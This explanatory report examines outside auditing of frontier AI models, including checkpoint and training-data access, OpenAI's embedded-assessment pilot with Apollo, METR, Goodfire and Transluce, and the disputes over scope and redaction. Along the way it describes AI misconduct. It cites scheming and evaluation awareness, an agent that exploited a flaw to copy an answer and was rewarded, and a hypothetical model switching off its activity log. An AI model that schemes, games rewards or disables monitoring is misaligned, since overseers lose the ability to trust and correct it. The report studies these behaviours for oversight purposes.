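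The experiment doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. Much of it measured what models reported about themselves, and Zhong and colleagues say the effect was not obviously harmful in the situations they tried. In practice, it means a tester's login details can affect the results. Auditors can vary the name on the account without special access, but they would need earlier versions of the model or access to its internals to find out why it reacts to Askell's name, or when in training it started to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

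### A few days before launch

Outside evaluators have sometimes had more than twenty working days with a model before release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes no time. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that even the US government's testing centre lacks the time and access for rigorous tests. Testing the final version also delays the launch until the test ends, so the company has a reason to keep it short. Retraining the model at that point would delay the launch further.

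This part of the argument rests more on incentives than on a count of cases. In the best-known case, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against deploying it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo later compared that version with the released one. Scheming had fallen by half when the prompt gave the model no goal and no encouragement, but had not changed significantly when the prompt strongly pushed a goal. The model had evidently been changed before release, but the comparison doesn't show that Apollo's advice was the reason.

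### What a look inside adds

The argument for deeper access goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary by Apollo Research, one of the groups that took part, says auditors should establish both what a model does and why.

With black-box access, a tester has to guess which prompts will make a model misbehave. With the weights, the tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a forbidden answer, and keep making the changes that raise it. This finds failures that guesswork would miss, so a test that finds none is stronger evidence that the model behaves well. The tester can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it has identified a test or a user, even when its written reasoning mentions neither. Methods for reading that activity are still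 imperfect, so finding no signs wouldn't prove much.

Casper and colleagues also asked for documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, which they called "outside-the-box" access. Two years later, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) turned part of this into a detailed proposal. It focuses on post-training, the later part of training, when the developer shapes how the model behaves.

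| Assessment | What the outsider sees | What it might reveal | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and raw reasoning from saved versions | A bad tendency that appears midway and later drops out of sight | A rival could copy the model if it got the reasoning in bulk |
| Data inspection | Training examples, practice tasks, rewards | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | The outsider learns trade secrets that fit in a few sentences |
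| Process review | A log of problems during training and what the developer did about them | How often the developer trained a warning sign away | Lower, because the developer could redact the log |

The case for checkpoint tests depends on Apollo's argument that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't make sense of its reasoning. An earlier version might not meet both conditions. For example, it might write down a plan that later versions no longer spell out. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. Scheming could also be hidden from the start, in which case neither early nor late tests would find it.

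The argument for inspecting training data has firmer support, because the Hugging Face investigation found a real example. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working. Axios describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. An auditor testing the finished model might find that it cheats, but could see from the training records that the company was rewarding it for cheating, a problem an engineer can fix. OpenAI found this problem itself, after the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as one of models using "misaligned strategies" to solve hard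 tasks.

Process reviews address the subtler risk that a company teaches its model to write reassuring reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Engineers might notice alarming reasoning halfway through training and add examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. Each such fix may be sensible, but enough of them may have this effect, and the final version will look clean. An auditor could use the log to count the fixes, though Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how many are too many.

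None of this is much use if the auditor can't ask questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, because more access doesn't automatically make an audit more reliable. At the first level, which they recommend as a baseline for all leading AI, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

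At the third and fourth levels the auditor takes progressively less for granted, and at the fourth it can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet, so even an auditor working at the company's offices with access to the weights can't currently rule out that the company is hiding something important.

The scale is useful because it stops a company from presenting three weeks of testing as a full audit. But staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce are among the paper's many co-authors, and these organisations would probably do some of the audits. Apollo also says it intends to carry out the training assessments it recommends. The arguments may still be right, but the people best placed to judge them often have something to gain.

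### The case against starting early

A verdict on a checkpoint doesn't carry over to the finished product, because the developer may go on training the model, add filters or abandon it altogether. The two versions of Opus 4 differed by half on one measure. Finished models change too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, instead describes testing a model in training when it passes the previous best, and again after release if the company adds something significant, such as web search. This addresses the problem fairly well, but it means paying for the same work several times.

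Early results can also mislead. Apollo Research is still unsure whether its advice on Opus 4 was right or too cautious, and says its tests do not separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Models also behave oddly at some stages of training, and Apollo Research thinks that a rise and later fall in ordinary faults, such as ignoring instructions, is a weaker sign of hidden scheming. An auditor that published every alarming result from a checkpoint would frighten people about behaviour no user would encounter, and make other companies less willing to give auditors access. A developer could also train against the auditor's tests. The scores would improve, but the auditor would need new tests to find out whether the model had improved too.

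Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, because a model's weights can be worth a great deal to a thief and each additional person with access is another person they could be stolen through. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) support deeper outside evaluation on the condition that safeguards protect both the company's data and the evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators have secrets to protect too. If the developer sees the test questions, it can train the model on them.

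Companies can reduce some of the risk of exposing their secrets to auditors. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that somebody could pass on in a sentence, such as a clever training method. Auditors can work with bulk data on the company's machines, with a strict limit on how much can leave. For a training method, about all a company can do is make people sign a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The auditor could also send the company grading instructions and get back only the scores, though it would then have to trust the company to run them honestly. Financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle their clients' secrets too, but an AI researcher who remembers a training method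 could possibly use it to build a competing product, which an accountant couldn't do with a client's figures.

Company staff also know their own systems better than outside auditors do. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point for the industry, and Apollo concedes it but replies that staff look for faults that interfere with a working product, while a model that schemes quietly may work perfectly well. This is plausible for scheming but less convincing for cheating on tasks, which annoys customers and which developers already have good reason to fix.

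The last objection matters most to rights groups, because many social harms arise only when people use a product. Strangers produced Grok's pictures of undressed women by replying to other people's posts on a public network. A tester alone with a checkpoint would have seen only that the model could edit a photograph. But when Chiodo suggested sampling models that can't detect that they are being observed, Steinhardt told Krywko that looking at real use doesn't let you anticipate problems. Both points are right about different harms, so an auditor who can only test before release or only study real use will miss things.

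### Who gains from early access?

Specialist evaluators gain the most from early access because they look for deception, sabotage and hacking skill, which can do damage inside the company, and they have the staff to interpret training records.

A public-interest group would gain much less from a checkpoint. The groups that tested chatbots on voting rules used the developer interface, so Anthropic could answer that it lacked some of the safeguards in its app. A raw checkpoint would have even fewer safeguards, which would strengthen that reply. The groups needed the version voters would see, a few weeks before its release, and permission to send it thousands of questions in English and Spanish. A developer could give them this access at the very end of development, without handing over any weights.

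Transluce could run its simulated conversations with people in crisis on an unreleased model, when the company could still fix any problems Transluce found. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover, so early audits needn't be limited to hacking or models that scheme. In practice, technical groups would have to run the tests, but they would need help from people who understand suicide or discrimination.

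### Inspecting a model and influencing its design

"Early involvement" can mean inspecting a checkpoint and reporting on what the developer has made, or helping to decide what the developer will make. To influence the design, a disability organisation might ask for different training data, or a women's group might argue that an image tool should never alter a photograph of a stranger. Both groups would need the plans while they can still be changed, and a person at the company with the authority to change them, but neither would need to see a checkpoint.

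Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Their role is to inspect, and OpenAI still decides what to build. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in those decisions. OpenAI had already shown how that can happen when its staff saw the message board in May and the tests continued until July.

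A group that has persuaded a company to adopt a safeguard is badly placed to judge whether it works, because the group would be assessing its own advice. It may also find it awkward to criticise a product it helped shape. Rights groups could instead debate the plans, while evaluators who had no part in them test the finished model. If a company asks civil society only to test a finished image tool, it will learn whether the tool resists misuse, but no outsider will have had a chance to question whether the tool should be built at all.

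## What access do AI companies now give outside groups?

Until September 2026, AI companies mostly let outsiders in to test models, and gave them little say in what the company would build. The company chose the group, set the dates and signed a contract with it. Then several company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and two of them promised access close to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. By early December, one of them had publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the group's assignment.

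### Short tests under contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company's older arrangement worked. Some groups ran their own tests on a model, others reviewed OpenAI's methods, and individual experts scored the model on tasks from their own fields. For GPT-5, testers received early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology got versions with and without safeguards, because testers can't measure how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses every question about them. Several groups could also read the model's raw reasoning.

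In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. So outsiders were already seeing some unfinished models, but not for long. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators had made public, including these:

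| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list is a rough guide, because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, miclchen only spot-checked it, and the list omits every model with no disclosed testing period. Still, none of the listed tests lasted the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second one two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop.

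The contract excerpts that OpenAI published required an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also made unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own results and the terms of the contract confidential. Read strictly, these rules meant an evaluator needed permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to.

METR (2025) gives an example of what this approval could involve. METR had reviewed OpenAI's methods for judging the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and had recommended clearer criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous. To show how OpenAI had followed up, METR mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed this passage at the request of OpenAI, which treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, and it was able to tell readers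 what kind of passage it had removed. But the passage was evidence of how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice, which is one of the main things a reader would want from an outside review.

Early in 2026, four companies gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each provided access to its most capable internal model and private information about how staff used AI and how the company monitored it. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies approved which private information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of product launches.

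Outside groups also continued to run ordinary model tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a catalogue of its work, includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026. This was the same week as the Hugging Face incident, which involved Sol and one other model and which METR and Redwood Research later investigated.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and use its internal systems. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded the same day by promising "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's promise to Anthropic's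 announcement and to the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed the field. According to Apollo Research, the pledges covered training, evaluation and deployment, which is far more than a week of access to a nearly finished model.

Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. Employees of an AI company don't all see the same things, and somebody in the sales team may well see less of an unreleased model than METR did in early 2026. Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which tried to pin them down. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation organisations. It lists five minimum conditions:

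1. **Independence.** Evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and don't belong to the company or do other significant business with it.
2. **Different viewpoints.** The company brings in several organisations with relevant technical expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The redaction process has a time limit and can protect only critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
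4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to employees one to one.

The fifth condition specifies which employee to compare with. It also makes the pledge much more demanding, because the people who assess risks for a company tend to have some of the widest access in it.

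OpenAI soon published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay, and it makes sense for a flaw that a criminal could exploit. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's tests are poor, because criminals gain little from that news and the delay mostly spares the company embarrassment.

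### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under an accord with the White House, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
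|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Specialist evaluator that also offers software | Company | Non-profit | Non-profit |
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Part of its team for six weeks from early December |
| What it examines | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Training runs, using the model's internal activity | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
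| Checkpoints and records | Selected checkpoints and unreleased models, training data, records of fixes, monitoring systems | Model internals | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Contact with employees | Approved contacts; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Under OpenAI's general protocol | A point of contact; published terms list no interviews |
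| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | Findings as the work goes on | After redaction | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |

On paper, OpenAI offered Apollo all three kinds of evidence that Apollo had wanted from a training run. Apollo plans to use this evidence to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Testing claims, unlike an open-ended search, lets Apollo report that OpenAI's evidence doesn't support a claim even if Apollo never catches a model doing anything wrong.

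METR's first assignment is to examine a single run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators found that OpenAI had rewarded cheating in this kind of training. Within the agreed run and resources, METR chooses what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring systems once, and the two have provisionally agreed on another monitor assessment.

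Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire is still closer to a consultant than to an auditor because its findings go first to OpenAI's staff.

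Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any agreement. Transluce will mainly examine OpenAI's tests, and secondarily its models. If the tests are poor, OpenAI's reassuring results don't mean much, and outsiders would not have known, because most of the tests have never been public. Transluce can also run its own tests on the available models. It may ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

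### From discovery to publication

To see how the rules work together, suppose an Apollo researcher is reviewing behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged and finds that a model switched off its activity log before starting a task. The researcher wants to know whether this has happened before.

The researcher can ask one of the employees OpenAI has approved as contacts. If an engineer who isn't an approved contact hears about the question and gets in touch, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, but an engineer still couldn't share awkward information without the company knowing.

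Suppose the approved contact replies that models did the same thing twice in the spring, and that the team changed the training to stop it. Apollo can't publish this on the contact's word. It needs an attestation, which is a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the claim, or it has to verify the claim independently, perhaps from the records of changes to training. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

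Attestation makes sense because an engineer may misremember or know about only one team, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it has confirmed. But OpenAI is probably least willing to confirm the accounts that embarrass it most. Apollo would then have to find a document, and it can search only the records OpenAI has opened.

Next, OpenAI reads the draft. It can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, such as a description of the training method, even when a conclusion depends on it, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo might therefore report that a model disabled its log and that OpenAI had seen this before, but leave out how the fix worked. It could add that readers can't judge the fix without this detail. Apollo calls this freedom to explain its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential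 to the pilot.

Transluce has described how its disagreements with OpenAI are handled. A dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the unredacted report, so OpenAI's executives can't withhold findings from the people who oversee them, though the public may not see every finding in full.

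Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. If it had made the hypothetical finding about the disabled log, and OpenAI had never released the model, the public would not learn about the log. This is the most serious restriction in any of the published terms. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could have studied the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, found the problem in advance and been unable to tell anyone outside OpenAI and its oversight committee.

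### OpenAI's terms and the five conditions

Transluce does well on independence. It has editorial control of its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing and office space. Each person Transluce sends also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable if outsiders are to handle valuable secrets. The programme's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Goodfire fits the independence condition less easily, because the letter rules out other significant business with the host company and Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI improve its models.

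OpenAI has brought in several organisations, as the second condition requires, but their work overlaps a good deal. All four are examining whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. This is a reasonable start after the Hugging Face attack, but this first phase leaves out biological weapons, discrimination and most of the other harms outside groups study.

Transparency has improved the most since 2025. Transluce now publishes contract terms on its website that used to be confidential, and Apollo can tell readers which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI's right to redact is still broader than the letter would allow. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Under a narrower list, like the one in the letter, OpenAI would have to say which interest each redaction protects.

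Transluce's published terms don't cover what would happen after a harsh report. Transluce hopes to carry out a broader assessment early in 2027, but the details aren't final, so OpenAI may be deciding how much further access to grant at about the time it reads the first report. A company in that position could obstruct an auditor without suing, simply by replying slowly to emails.

The terms fall furthest short on the fifth condition. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be letting only two of the four assessors talk to employees, and that none of the four could read Slack, where staff message each other. Such access matters because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have learned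 about the agents' message board, for example, without guessing that it existed.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating that attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied to critics that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The industry hasn't agreed on a standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had a detailed proposal to accept or reject.

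There is a decent case for some of the limits. Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have much more access, also recommend precautions used in other industries, such as giving evaluators only the information their role requires, using temporary accounts that expire automatically, and appointing one person to coordinate requests. Somebody who evaluates several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. A company's Slack also contains a lot that has nothing to do with safety, including private matters that staff never expected an outsider to read. An evaluator working under these precautions may do very good work, but doesn't have the kind of access Altman had promised, which was similar to an employee's.

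Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

### The dispute over Apollo's assignment

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that the statement was a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. Chen said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

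Meinke's description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, monitoring systems, and records of flagged behaviour. The word "selected" gives OpenAI some discretion, and Chen's use of "initial" suggests that more access may follow. But if Meinke is right about the current scope, Apollo can't do most of what it set out to do. Data from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is one of the four claims. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

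EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that when Apollo entered the pilot, it had already said the terms fell below its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's announcement calls the project a pilot "towards" such evaluations. The talks were still under way on 5 December, so the final scope may be wider than the one Meinke described.

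The dispute suggests that meta-transparency has some value. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, Meinke would probably have needed OpenAI's written approval to describe the scope of the work. In 2026 he could complain within weeks, and the public could compare his complaint with the announcement, but he couldn't make OpenAI hand anything over.

### Anthropic

Anthropic made the first pledge, but its earlier record with outside testers was mixed. It had invited METR to review its report on sabotage risk and shared an internal model for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Yet UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by miclchen, Anthropic said the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was on "fairly short notice". UK AISI received an early snapshot of that model a week before its launch.

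On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. According to NPR's summary, METR found that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of new models. This worried people who fear recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI builds more powerful AI without human researchers. Some of them called for new regulation.

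No one could have established this by testing the public version of Claude. How fast a company's research is moving depends on its staff, its computers and how it uses its own models, so an auditor has to examine the company. A pre-release test would not naturally have covered this question either, because the acceleration happens whether or not Anthropic releases anything. METR's assessment is an example of what outsiders can learn only through access to a company's internal work.

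Of the five conditions, this assessment is most clearly relevant to transparency. METR published a conclusion that led people to demand regulation of Anthropic, the company it had assessed, and a company with a veto over publication might have been tempted to use it. But this wasn't the hardest possible test of editorial freedom, because Anthropic sells Claude, and a finding that Claude makes researchers much faster is also good publicity. We would learn more from seeing how Anthropic handled a report that its security was poor.

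The other conditions are harder to judge from a published report. One assessment by METR doesn't meet the letter's call for a range of organisations. The published report also doesn't show that METR saw everything a senior Anthropic employee would see, or that Anthropic would welcome METR back after a more damaging report. On 18 November, NPR still described Anthropic's embedded programme as something the company had said it would set up. OpenAI has attracted more criticism, partly because its assessors published terms that people could criticise, so the amount of criticism isn't a reliable guide to which company is more open.

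### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter welcomes posts by five company leaders as calls to embed outside evaluators. The five are Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI; none is from Meta.

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and all four gave METR the same kinds of access. Microsoft and xAI did not take part. Meta therefore showed an outside group more than xAI did in that exercise, even though xAI's leader joined the September calls and Meta's did not.

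In 2024, Google also gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro before its release. That was longer than many evaluators later got from other companies, but the testers had only black-box access. Microsoft's best-documented role is testing another company's model. Its red team used more than 70 experts and spent several weeks attacking several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5. Few non-profits could assemble a team that large, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its work can't substitute for a third-party audit.

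Apollo describes the September statements as "commitments" by AI companies, while the letter describes them as "calls". "Calls" seems safer for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI's pilot shows how much of the substance a company settles later, when it has to name the evaluators, open particular records and decide who can talk to whom.

### Public-interest groups

None of OpenAI's four assessors is a public-interest group. Transluce comes closest, because it is a non-profit that has studied child safety and how chatbots treat people in a mental-health crisis. But its pilot covers OpenAI's alignment tests, and the people it sends will look for deception and cheating. The groups that counted Grok's images or checked chatbots' answers about voting have no equivalent role in the programme.

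The five conditions wouldn't necessarily change this. The second calls for different viewpoints, but it also requires each embedded organisation to have deep technical expertise. A disability organisation might know a great deal about how a product could exclude people and still not qualify. Some people who work on rights signed the letter in a personal capacity, including Joy Buolamwini, who carried out the Gender Shades study, and Miranda Bogen of CDT. The letter says that embedded evaluations should complement other forms of access for independent researchers, but doesn't specify them.

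OpenAI does consult people with other kinds of knowledge, including a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being, which advise it on mental health among other things. Advisers like these may influence a product earlier than an auditor could. However, OpenAI describes them as part of its own safety work, and advising a company privately is different from publishing a judgement on it.

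The method OpenAI uses with individual experts might suit public-interest groups better than an embedded team. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version that didn't refuse requests and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. They didn't need to read training records or analyse the model's internals. A suicide-prevention charity could examine an unreleased chatbot similarly, using conversations like those its volunteers have every day. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, though, the charity would need written approval to publish what the chatbot said.

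## Can auditors stay independent of a company that controls their access?

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for the pilot, but it could decline the broader assessment that Transluce hopes to carry out in 2027. This dependence creates a conflict of interest, and fees and donations add problems of their own.

### The next invitation

One reader of Buck's post on risk assessment compared AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which the reader said kept quiet about years of fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck replied that Redwood Research is mostly not in this position, because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with AI companies and losing them "would be a bummer" but wouldn't threaten its survival. A public-interest group that tests released products is even less exposed to this pressure, but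 an evaluator set up to test unreleased models has little to do if companies stop inviting it.

An evaluator that fears losing access could go easy on a company without writing a false report. It could choose a question less likely to expose problems, or write that the evidence was limited when it thought the company was wrong. Readers would have trouble noticing this, because careful researchers with nothing to fear also write cautiously.

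The need for access can also affect the form of a report. Buck describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. He thinks comparisons help pressure companies to behave better, but also give a company more to lose by sharing its secrets with an assessor. If METR gave up a ranking in return for seeing four companies' internal models, the trade was probably worth it. But a legislator couldn't learn from the report which company was the most careless.

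An evaluator could give a company the worst mark for anything it refuses to show, so that the company gains nothing by hiding an embarrassing result. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded AI companies, tried something like this and at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Staff who think their company's security is better than its mark have an easy excuse to ignore the rest of the assessment.

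Better contracts would help auditors stay independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on the arrangements for access and computing as well as on the evaluator. It recommends that joint testing programmes put the terms of access in writing, share them with participants and make them last several years. Kenya's access in a joint test of AI agents fell short of this, because it came through the exercise itself and the public record didn't give its duration or renewal terms. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is far more open, but it lasts six weeks.

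*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, because a developer could otherwise restrict access halfway through or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. The agreement also has to be precise. OpenAI and Apollo both announced their plans publicly, and within weeks they were arguing about how much of OpenAI's work the assessment covered.

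### Scope and secrecy

A company can influence an audit by choosing its scope, even if it never alters the findings. OpenAI did this when it limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week in July, which left out the earlier warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies also select the vendors for third-party assessments. This is true of the evaluators OpenAI has embedded, but not of AI Forensics or Amnesty.

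Confidentiality is harder to judge because companies do have secrets worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an account of what Anthropic removed. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, but its contract let it redact any non-public information, which is more than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow.

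METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material, so it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

Buck calls the general practice "evidence-laundering", a provisional term he doesn't mean negatively. The auditor turns private facts into a public conclusion that readers have to take on trust. This is often the only way to get any conclusion. For example, a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be close to a set of instructions for its rivals. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and researchers with a different view of the field can't examine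 the same evidence to challenge METR's interpretation.

When Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge, he said the company couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that this limit will hold. "Redactions are going to be a political and commercial question," she told Krywko. METR's right to disclose redactions partly addresses this problem. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they can see how much is missing, so heavy redaction will make them somewhat suspicious of the company.

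*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists company-managed devices among the possible security measures, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. If all the notes are on a company laptop, the evaluator may be unable to consult them when the company disputes a finding six months later.

### People who change sides

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the Forum's twelve member organisations and argues that evaluators and AI companies draw on the same small group of people. The paper's examples include Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the members, and used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who helped advise Transluce when it was starting out.

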